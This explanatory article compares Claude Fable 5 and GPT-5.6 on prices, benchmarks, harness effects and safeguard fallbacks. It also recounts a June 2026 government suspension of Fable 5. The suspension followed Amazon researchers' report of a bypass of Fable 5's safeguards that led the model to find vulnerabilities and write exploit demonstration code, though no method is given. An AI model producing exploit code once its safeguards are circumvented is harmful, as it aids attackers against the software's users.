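# GPT-5.6 versus Claude Fable 5: the head-to-head tests of mid-2026

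## The two model families and how they reached customers

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 are large language models. They are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software, and do office and research work. The AI company Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July as three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI published a row-by-row comparison with Fable 5 that day, and outside testers soon published their own comparisons.

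### What each company sells

Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 is open only to vetted organizations and, according to Anthropic's launch post, has some of the safeguards lifted. The first users of Mythos 5 were the members of Project Glasswing, a group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic had given them an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, but kept it from the wider public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. With Fable 5, Anthropic meant to sell similar ability to everyone, with filters that block dangerous uses.

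OpenAI divides the GPT-5.6 family by capability and price. Sol is the flagship, Terra the mid-priced model and Luna the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra as roughly level with the company's previous model, GPT-5.5, at half the price. The number in a model's name marks its generation and the word marks its tier. OpenAI can update each tier on its own schedule.

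Both companies charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a word fragment. Input tokens are everything the model receives, including instructions, documents and tool results. Output tokens are everything it produces, including its reasoning before it answers, and they cost five or six times as much as input tokens.

| Model | Who it is for | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
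|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | General use | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Vetted organizations | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General use, flagship | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | General use, mid-priced | $2.50 | $15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General use, cheapest | $1 | $6 |

### Why cheaper tokens can make a dearer task

Sol's input tokens cost half as much as Fable 5's, and its output tokens cost three-fifths as much. As The Decoder pointed out when Fable 5 appeared, the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses.

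Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that Fable 5 fixes a software bug using 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. That costs $1.00 plus $0.50, or $1.50. If Sol uses 220,000 input tokens and 30,000 output tokens to fix the same bug, it costs $1.10 plus $0.90, or $2.00, a third more than Fable 5 despite Sol's lower prices per token. If the two models use input and output in the same proportions, Sol becomes more expensive somewhere between 1.67 and 2 times Fable 5's token count. Luna would have to use at least eight times as many tokens as Fable 5 to become more expensive. A model with lower prices can also use fewer tokens, which reduces its bill further.

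Two testers who run the same task can get quite different bills if they use caching differently. A model working through a long task usually receives the whole history of the task again at every step. Both companies store that repeated text and charge a tenth of the normal input price for reusing it. Storing it costs 1.25 times the normal price, or twice the normal price if an Anthropic customer wants it kept for an hour.

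Token use depends heavily on reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before and while it answers. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists five levels for Fable 5: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The default is high, and customers cannot turn the thinking off altogether, according to Anthropic's reference page, *Claude Fable 5*. OpenAI introduced its own max level with GPT-5.6, one step above xhigh.

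The effort setting controls more than thinking. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) describes it as a control on the total amount of work, including how many files the model opens, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before it checks back with the user. Each company defines its own levels, so "high" may not mean the same amount of work for a Claude model as for a GPT model.

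### Agents, harnesses and ultra

Many of the summer's tests ran the models as agents. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps. At each step it calls a tool, for example to search a folder or run a program, then reads the result and chooses what to do next, until it decides the task is finished. The software that gives the model its tools and instructions and returns the results is called a harness. Anthropic's harness for programming is Claude Code and OpenAI's is Codex, though testers often write their own.

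A harness can help one model more than another. OpenAI said in a post for developers that it had trained GPT-5.6 to keep its reasoning from one turn to the next, compress long conversations and divide work among several agents. If a harness doesn't support these features, testers measure GPT-5.6 without some of what OpenAI trained it to use. Whether that is fair depends on the purpose of the test.

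Ultra is an OpenAI setting in which several GPT-5.6 agents, four by default, work on one task in parallel. According to OpenAI's public launch post, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), ultra uses more tokens but produces better results in less time. Sol's ultra scores therefore reflect the work of several agents, rather than the single agent used at max effort. Subscribers on OpenAI's Plus plan and above could use ultra in Codex from launch, and developers could build something similar through a trial feature of the API.

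### When another model answers for Fable 5

Anthropic guards Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen each exchange for possible misuse. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry can trigger this fallback, as can signs of distillation, the practice of collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.

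Anthropic made the classifiers deliberately broad so that it could release Fable 5 early, accepting that they would also catch harmless questions. In biology and chemistry, it set them to divert most requests. Anthropic reported that the fallback occurred in under 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. The 5% figure comes from early data on ordinary customers, most of whom were presumably not asking about viruses or software exploits, so it is a poor guide to how often the fallback would occur in a test made up of such questions.

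When a request to Fable 5 is flagged on Anthropic's API, the developer receives a refusal, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. To have another Claude model answer instead, the developer must switch on an automatic retry or write one. A published score for "Fable 5" may therefore include some answers by Opus 4.8, or some refusals, depending on the tester's setup.

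GPT-5.6 also has classifiers that check its output during generation. In higher-risk cases, the system can pause while a larger model reviews the conversation, then withhold the answer. At the public launch, OpenAI let ChatGPT and Codex users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the US government intervened. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) traces the intervention to the evening of Thursday 11 June, when Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later said the technique led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. At least five other companies called officials that night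 and the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and customers had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The order barred only foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

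Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained in the letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) by Reuters, which obtained a copy. David Sacks, formerly the administration's chief adviser on AI, wrote in a post summarized by Fortune (2026) that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly after he refused. A senior official was harsher, blaming the company's "recklessness" in comments to Fox Business, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

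Anthropic complied and objected the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It wrote that no one had yet found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behavior at once. It also argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a product, no developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses.

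The main dispute is over how dangerous the bypass was, and the more specific evidence favors Anthropic. The company, which has an interest in the result, later tested eight other models, including some much weaker than Fable 5 and some from competitors, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and reached a similar view, telling Axios that the researchers had asked the questions an ordinary defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. A government official argued that models at the level of Mythos should be considered separately. That argument concerns the underlying model's ability, so it would hold even if this bypass were trivial.

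The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies in a 2018 export-control law. An expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that power before. Specialists doubted that it applied, since customers use a model like Fable 5 remotely and don't receive a copy. It was unsettled whether a provider exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply, a question raised in an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

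### The restricted preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing its own launch while Fable 5 was off the market. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

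The preview began the next day with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). They could use the three models through Codex and the developer interface, while ChatGPT users had to wait. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, another DeepLearning.AI article, notes that approved organizations could also get versions with relaxed safeguards. OpenAI told Fortune that during the selection it shared names and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

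OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and no export order backed the request. But the company wrote in its preview post that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and defenders. OpenAI said it had agreed only because this looked like the fastest way to a broad release.

Both companies were waiting for rules that did not yet exist. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order telling agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to powerful models, for up to 30 days before release. Critics thought the improvised version in force that month amounted to a licensing system with no published criteria and no appeal. Roytburg and Nolan quote two of them, Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab. The White House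 rejected the description. When OpenAI got what a source called a green light for its full launch, an official told Axios that no permission was "required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models (*Scoop*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had just been through, although the official could fairly say that an export control and a release license are different instruments.

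Anthropic's objection differed from OpenAI's. Even in its protest of 12 June, Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a law set out a transparent and fair process grounded in technical facts. It repeated this at the end of the month and asked for binding rules that apply equally to every leading developer.

### Both models on sale

The government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic in stages. On 26 June, the day the GPT-5.6 preview started, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organizations without a license, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.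 Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, first on its own services and then through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some customers soon complained of worse performance. Anthropic acknowledged that some ordinary coding tasks would now fall back to Opus 4.8 and promised to narrow the classifier. It also committed to giving government evaluators earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a bypass is.

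OpenAI's partners had early access for about two weeks. Specialists at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests on GPT-5.6, with OpenAI engineers on hand in Washington. On 9 July, OpenAI released all three models to the public through ChatGPT, Codex and the developer interface.

Nobody outside the two companies could run the public versions of both models side by side until 1 July. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and then gone for nearly three weeks, and it was still switched off when GPT-5.6 reached its first outside users on 26 June. For the eight days after 1 July, only the preview partners could compare the two. They included a few individuals, among them the business professor Ethan Mollick, according to ndurner's *GPT 5.6 release*. Everyone else had to wait until 9 July, and any Fable 5 results saved from its first three days predated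 the new classifier.

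## OpenAI's launch comparison of 9 July

OpenAI promoted GPT-5.6 as efficient, promising more useful work per token and per dollar. Its launch post compared the model with Claude Fable 5, which it treated as the main rival, on general ability, coding and long professional tasks. On two indexes run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol came within a point of Fable 5 in general ability and beat it by 2.8 points in coding, both times at a lower estimated cost.

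The widest margin was on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, where Sol scored 53.6 and Fable 5 scored 40.5. At medium reasoning effort, Sol still led by 11.4 points at about a quarter of the estimated cost. OpenAI reported that Terra and Luna also beat Fable 5, at around one-sixteenth of the estimated cost. On a later version of the exam's leaderboard, Sol is still much cheaper, but its lead is about five points instead of 13.

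### How Agents' Last Exam works

A team led from the University of California, Berkeley, built the exam with more than 250 industry experts. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. The team derived the fields from the US government's classification of occupations, leaving out work that is mostly physical. The experts submit projects they have already finished, which often took days or weeks. Reviewers screen each project, engineers turn it into a runnable test, and a committee of experts checks the reference answer. The team has published about 150 tasks and keeps the rest private so that developers cannot train models on them.

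The public tasks vary widely. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the project, lists some examples on its *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard page. In one, the agent turns a company's annual filing into structured financial data. In another, it sets up a mold-flow simulation and reports fill times and pressures. In a third, it finds out why a payment system is failing.

For each task, the agent gets a virtual computer with the necessary applications installed, a description of the job and a folder of input files. It can run commands, write code and operate programs with a mouse and keyboard. In the runs for the paper, it had up to five hours. A grading program then compares the agent's output files with a hidden reference and gives a score between 0 and 1. Usually the work must first meet a basic condition, for example that a file opens or that a cutting tool's path causes no collision. Work that fails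 this condition gets zero, and work that meets it is scored for quality. For a minority of tasks, such as those involving video clips, an AI judge answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the result.

The organizers summarize these scores with a mean score, which includes partial credit, and a pass rate, which is the share of tasks that earned full credit. An agent that earns 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0 on four tasks has a mean score of 60% and a pass rate of 25%.

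In the results that circulated in June, GPT-5.5 in Codex had a pass rate of 24.0% and Fable 5 in Claude Code had 22.0%, a difference of about three tasks on a public set of 152. OpenAI's headline in July used the mean score instead. Fable 5's 22.0% pass rate and 40.5 mean score can therefore both be right, but only the mean score is comparable with Sol's 53.6.

### Why the 13-point lead shrank

OpenAI gave two scores for Sol in the same post, 53.6 in the text and 52.7 in the table, without explaining the difference. The score in the text matches the public leaderboard. The table's other GPT scores also differ from the leaderboard by up to a point, some higher and some lower, which suggests the table's scores come from separate runs. When Sun and colleagues repeated runs with the same setup, scores within a group of tasks typically varied by one to three points, so a 0.9-point difference is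 not unusual.

Fable 5's score is a bigger problem. OpenAI's table puts it at 40.5, below the 45.2 of Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model whose pass rate in June (15.8%) was much lower than Fable 5's. The two scores probably come from different dates. The approximate June figures below average the mean scores that Sun and colleagues published for three groups of tasks, weighted by the number of tasks in each group.

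| Model | Paper, June (approximate) | OpenAI's table, 9 July | Archived leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 40 | 40.5 | 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42 | 46.9 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 45.2 | 45.1 |

OpenAI's table appears to combine newer results for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the June result for Fable 5. The organizers are more likely to have rerun some models with different settings than to have changed the exam much, since the scores of other models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7, barely changed between the paper and the leaderboard. The estimated cost of running Fable 5 rose from about $2,400 to $4,340, which would fit a run at higher effort. Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 for most of the time between the June results and OpenAI's launch, so OpenAI may have had no newer score to use on 9 July.

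On the archived leaderboard, Sol leads Fable 5 by 4.9 points in mean score and by the same margin in pass rate, 30.6% to 25.7%. In the hardest group of 38 tasks, Fable 5 fully passes 3 and Sol 2, though Sol earns more partial credit. Terra and Luna remain ahead of Fable 5 overall, Luna by less than one point. The exam now uses a revised set of 122 tasks. Sol passed 30.3% of those, well behind the newest models, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*.

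Opus 4.8 also did some of the work credited to Fable 5. In June, Fable 5's safeguards intervened on about 35% of the exam's tasks, often handing them to Opus 4.8 partway through because a classifier mistook a science question for a dangerous one. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives pass rates of 22.8% for the tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for those it handed over. The tasks it handed over may have been harder, so the difference doesn't show exactly how much the safeguards lowered the pass rate. Even on the tasks it completed alone, Fable 5 was a point behind GPT-5.5. Snorkel AI cautions that Anthropic may not have served the full model during testing, so Fable 5's scores may be too low.

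The evidence for lower cost is stronger. Over the whole public set, Sol cost an estimated $772, less than a fifth as much as Fable 5. It used 3.8 million output tokens to Fable 5's 10.4 million, and about 760 million input tokens to Fable 5's 2.7 billion. Luna cost $235, about one-eighteenth as much as Fable 5. Terra cost $545, about one-eighth as much, so OpenAI's claim of one-sixteenth doesn't hold for it at the leaderboard's settings. Fable 5 was faster, with a total running time of 70 hours to Sol's 95.

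### The other rows with Fable 5

OpenAI's full table has nearly forty rows, and Fable 5 appears in fewer than half of them. The sections on computer use, cybersecurity, long documents and abstract reasoning have no column for Fable 5, though some include Claude Mythos 5. In the table below, a difference of two percentage points or less counts as a near tie.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Result |
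|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) | 52.7% | 40.5% | Sol ahead |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.8% | 83.1% | Sol ahead |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.6% | 92.6% | Near tie |
| FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 (advanced mathematics) | 89% | 87% | Near tie |
| gdp.pdf (multimodal) | 30.7% | 29.8% | Near tie |
| HealthBench Professional (health) | 60.5% | 60.9% | Near tie |
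| GDPval-AA v2 (office and professional work) | 1,747.8 | 1,759.6 | Near tie |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 58% | 61.7% | Fable 5 ahead |
| FrontierMath, tier 4 (hardest problems) | 83% | 87.8% | Fable 5 ahead |

Among the coding rows, Sol also led on DeepSWE, while Fable 5 was far ahead on SWE-Bench Pro.

Much of Sol's lead on Terminal-Bench comes from Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's June results, collected by R&D World (2026), were 84.3% for Fable 5 and 88.0% for Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model. Fable 5 hit a safety refusal on 20.9% of its attempts, which explains the difference, according to R&D World. Sol beat Mythos 5 by less than a point. The larger gap is still more relevant to a customer choosing between the two public products, because the refusals are part of Fable 5.

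Some Terminal-Bench scores changed between OpenAI's preview in June and its public launch. Tosea, which copied the figures from the preview, shows Terra and Fable 5 tied at 84.3%. By 9 July OpenAI was reporting 87.4% for Terra and 83.1% for Fable 5. GPT-5.5 and Luna had each gained about two points, and Sol's score had not changed. OpenAI did not explain the changes, and without them Terra would have no lead over Fable 5 on this test.

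GDPval-AA v2 is Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, a test with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, according to *DAYJOB* (2026), a paper on a similar test. In the original, experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which (*ShellBench*, 2026). The AA version reports Elo ratings, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. On the usual scale, Fable 5's lead of about 12 points over Sol means it would win roughly 52% of their direct comparisons. Sol has a much larger lead over GPT-5.5, about 250 points, which matters more to OpenAI's customers.

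On Toolathlon, Sol scored lower than both Fable 5 (61.7%) and Opus 4.8 (59.9%). Mythos 5 also scored 61.7%, so safeguards probably made little difference on this test.

Fable 5's FrontierMath results come from the research group Epoch AI, which ran the models at maximum effort in its own standard harness, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

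Every leading model scores close to the ceiling on GPQA Diamond, and Anthropic plans to stop reporting it. Fable 5's score also depends heavily on how refusals are counted. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 could answer the questions that Fable 5 refused, and at 55.56% when every refusal counted as a wrong answer. OpenAI's figure of 92.6% for Fable 5 is close to the higher score, so it almost certainly includes answers from Opus 4.8.

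### Simulated costs and times

For its efficiency charts, OpenAI simulated the cost and running time of each test offline instead of adding up actual bills or timing its models on the public service. According to the footnotes, it based the simulation on how its models behave in production and accounted for input tokens, generated tokens and the details of tool calls. OpenAI warns that real results may vary substantially.

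The simulation uses fast API speeds for time and regular API prices for cost. OpenAI sells faster service separately, as priority processing in the API and a fast mode in Codex, so a customer on the regular service may pay the charted price but wait longer than the charted time. For ultra, OpenAI counts the main agent's running time and the tokens and cost of all the agents.

The footnotes describe this method only for OpenAI's own models. OpenAI drew competitors without published token counts, times or costs as flat dotted lines, which suggests that it used reported figures for the rival costs it did plot. A claim such as "one-quarter the estimated cost" may therefore compare a simulated cost for Sol with someone else's estimate for Fable 5.

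Such estimates also depend heavily on caching. At the full list price, the 2.7 billion input tokens in Fable 5's run on Agents' Last Exam would cost $27,000. The leaderboard's estimate for the entire run is $4,340, so most of those tokens must have been priced as cached input. A company whose harness caches poorly could pay several times the published figure with either model.

OpenAI's estimates do not always favor its own model. OpenAI put Sol's cost on the Intelligence Index at roughly half of Fable 5's, while Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the index, put it at about a third.

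### What the developer gets to choose

OpenAI tested Sol at several effort settings on Agents' Last Exam and compared the results with a single Fable 5 result, labeled "adaptive reasoning". OpenAI could therefore take Sol's best score from one setting and a low cost from another. Sol's medium setting scored less than two points below its best result, so this didn't distort the score comparison much. The cost comparison is less even, because Fable 5 also has cheaper settings and OpenAI did not show how much accuracy Fable 5 would lose by using them.

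Scores also depend on the harness. Anthropic raised Opus 4.8's score on Terminal-Bench from 74.6% to 82.7% by switching harnesses, a bigger change than Sol's lead over Fable 5 on that test. On Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model made about three times as much difference as the choice among well-built harnesses. But GPT-5.5's pass rate ranged from 19.1% to 24.0% depending on the harness, and was highest with OpenAI's own Codex.

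Anthropic had made similar choices in June, when its main OpenAI rival was GPT-5.5. Fable 5 led on every row of Anthropic's table, according to Digital Applied (2026). In the figures R&D World collected, it led by 80.0% to 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, by 85.0% to 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, and by less than a percentage point on Terminal-Bench. Digital Applied also notes that GPT-5.5 was ahead on parts of long-document retrieval and abstract reasoning, so Anthropic's table can't have had separate rows for those parts.

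Digital Applied reports that Anthropic generally ran its own models at maximum effort, averaged five attempts, and took competitors' scores from their published documents. Using published scores avoids penalizing a rival's model for running in an unfamiliar harness, but it also means that the scores being compared may come from different setups. OpenAI seems to have used published scores in places too, since its SWE-Bench Pro figures for the Claude models match Anthropic's.

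Of the two tables, OpenAI's showed defeats more openly. It puts Sol about 15 points behind Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro and also behind on Toolathlon. But it leaves out Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which Anthropic had reported 59.0% for Mythos 5 and 41.4% for GPT-5.5. It also replaces OSWorld-Verified with the newer OSWorld 2.0, which has no result for Fable 5. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the change, but it removed a direct comparison that had favored Anthropic. Other rows, such as one on management consulting, come from OpenAI's internal tests, which outsiders cannot check.

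The row for BrowseComp, which tests web research, is the clearest case where the choice of scores to compare changes the winner. OpenAI claimed a new record of 92.2% for Sol in ultra, with several agents working together, and compared it with Anthropic's single-agent result of 88.0% for Mythos 5. With multiple agents, Mythos 5 had scored 93.3%, according to R&D World's table. Sol leads 90.4% to 88.0% when each model runs as a single agent, and Mythos 5 leads narrowly when each uses several, though the two companies' setups may differ in other ways.

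Old scores can also overstate Fable 5's performance. Anthropic's 80% on SWE-Bench Pro dates from June, before Fable 5 returned with its stricter classifier. Mercor, a company that runs its own AI benchmarks, tested both versions on a coding benchmark called APEX-SWE. The July version, which was the one on sale on the day of OpenAI's launch, did almost as well as the June one at connecting software systems, but its success rate at diagnosing faults from monitoring data fell from 69.67% to 50.33%.

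## Artificial Analysis's measurements

Two of the headline comparisons in OpenAI's launch post rest on indexes from Artificial Analysis. In *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), published the same day, Artificial Analysis disclosed that it had supported OpenAI with an evaluation of Sol, Terra and Luna before their release. It had done the same for Anthropic before the launch of Fable 5, according to its announcement of 9 June (Artificial Analysis (2026)). It also sells to the industry it ranks, and Artificial Analysis (2025) advertised benchmarking support and subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter to AI labs and other businesses. Both developers had the same kind of relationship with the tester, so there is no obvious reason to expect a bias toward either.

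### How nine tests become one score

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average. Version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 16 June, combines nine tests.

| Test | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Office and professional work | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 16% |
| τ³-Bench Banking | Customer service with tools | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 12% |
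| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge (8% for accuracy, 4% for not making up answers) | 12% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 6% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 6% |
| CritPt | Physics reasoning | 6% |

The first three tests, in which the model works as an agent, make up half of the index. A ten-point lead on Terminal-Bench adds 1.6 points to a model's index score, while the same lead on GPQA adds 0.6.

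These were the results in July. The costs for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 date from mid-June.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | 59.9 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 58.9 | $1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 55.7 | $1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (max) | 55.0 | $0.55 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 54.8 | $0.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | 51.2 | $0.21 |

Fable 5's score includes some answers from Opus 4.8, because Artificial Analysis tested it with the fallback switched on. In June the fallback occurred in about 8% of tasks, mostly science and knowledge questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* distinguishes this "practical" evaluation from a "pure" one, in which the tester tries to keep Opus 4.8's influence out of the score.

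This choice can change which model ranks first. Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond fell by almost 38 points when Vals AI counted its refusals as wrong answers. GPQA makes up 6% of the index, so a drop of that size would take 2.3 points off Fable 5's index score and put it behind Sol, even before counting refusals on Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience. Developers who have switched on the automatic retry get roughly the performance that Artificial Analysis measured, but without it Fable 5 performs worse, at least on scientific questions.

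### What a one-point gap means

A gap of one point is too small to show which model is more capable. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade three of the nine tests and updated the banking test. Most models' scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points, even though the tested models hadn't changed. Fable 5 still scored higher than Sol on the revised index, with 62 to Sol's 61 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

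Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on 9 June and 60 a week later, when version 4.1 replaced version 4.0. Artificial Analysis had dropped an instruction-following test that no longer separated the best models, brought in harder versions of three other tests and changed the weights. GPT-5.5 also fell by about five points, so Fable 5's lead over it stayed roughly the same.

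Comparing Fable 5's 64.9 from June with Sol's 59 from July would give Fable 5 a lead of about six points. Comparing Fable 5's 60 from July with Sol's 61 from after the August update would put Sol one point ahead. Artificial Analysis's *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists a score of only 47 for Sol on a still later version.

### A third of the cost, or half?

OpenAI and Artificial Analysis agreed on the scores but not on Sol's cost. OpenAI put it at roughly half of Fable 5's, and Artificial Analysis put it at about a third. OpenAI also reported that Sol finished tasks in 61% less time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* charts the costs at $1.04 for Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5, a ratio of 38%. Artificial Analysis had reported $3.25 for Fable 5 in June, and $1.04 is 32% of that, so "one third" may be a loose rounding or may come from the older figure.

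Artificial Analysis divides the total cost of running the index by the number of tasks, whereas OpenAI simulated its costs. To find that Sol costs half as much as Fable 5, OpenAI would have to put Sol at about $1.38 per task, or Fable 5 at about $2.08, or differ from Artificial Analysis by smaller amounts on both.

Different assumptions about caching could easily produce a difference that large. Artificial Analysis accounts for how often each provider reuses stored text at the discounted price. Between mid-June and July, its cost figure for Fable 5 fell by 15% on the Intelligence Index and by more than a quarter on its AA-Briefcase test, although Anthropic's prices had not changed. A new estimate of cache use could plausibly explain both drops. If OpenAI assumed less reuse for Sol than Artificial Analysis did, or more for Fable 5, OpenAI and Artificial Analysis would get different cost ratios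 from the same work.

They may also have averaged differently. Dividing by the number of tasks gives a short factual question the same weight as a long command-line session, and there are many more short questions. The current version of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, while Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, according to Artificial Analysis's general methodology page. If OpenAI gave more weight to long agent tasks, its ratio would probably be closer to half, because Sol's saving was smaller in Artificial Analysis's separate coding comparison.

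Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 probably explains little of the difference. The Decoder noted in June that requests handed to Opus 4.8 still count toward the bill, but they made up only a small share of the tasks.

On either figure Sol is much cheaper for nearly the same score.

### Why Terra is rarely the best buy

The costs above are for max effort. Dubach found in *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* that Sol cost more than twice as much at max as at high, for a gain of four points. Sol's total working time on the full set of tests rose from about 88 hours at high to roughly 270 at max.

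Artificial Analysis plotted the score and cost of every effort setting for all three GPT-5.6 models. For every Terra setting, a Luna or Sol setting scored higher at no extra cost or equally well for less. The "Pareto frontier", meaning the settings with no such alternative, therefore consisted only of Luna and Sol settings.

This can happen even though Sol's tokens cost twice as much as Terra's, because the more capable model can get the same result with less reasoning. If Dubach's proportions also held in July, Sol at high effort would have scored about 55 for at most a little over $0.50. Terra needed max effort to reach 55, at $0.55.

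The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka gave similar advice in a post quoted by the software engineer Addy Osmani. He recommended Luna at a higher effort setting over Terra for most agentic coding, but made an exception for Terra in ultra, which he preferred to Sol at xhigh. Osmani treated these rules as starting points for customers' own tests. The finding about Terra is also an average over the index's mix of tasks, and it concerns cost rather than speed.

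### The Coding Agent Index

For its Coding Agent Index, Artificial Analysis tests each model inside a coding harness. Version 1.1, in use at launch, gave equal weight to three tests: DeepSWE, which consists of long software engineering tasks; Terminal-Bench 2.0; and SWE-Atlas-QnA, in which the agent answers questions about how a codebase works. According to the *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, each agent attempts every task three times and the index uses the average.

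| Model and harness | Score | Cost per task relative to Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 80 | About 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex | 77.4 | About 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 77.2 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 74.6 | About 12% |

The relative costs are calculated from the percentages that Artificial Analysis published. Sol led on two of the three tests and tied for first with xAI's Grok 4.5 on the third, SWE-Atlas-QnA. Terra beat Fable 5 by only 0.2 points, so its advantage is its price. Luna finished 2.6 points behind Fable 5 at about an eighth of the cost.

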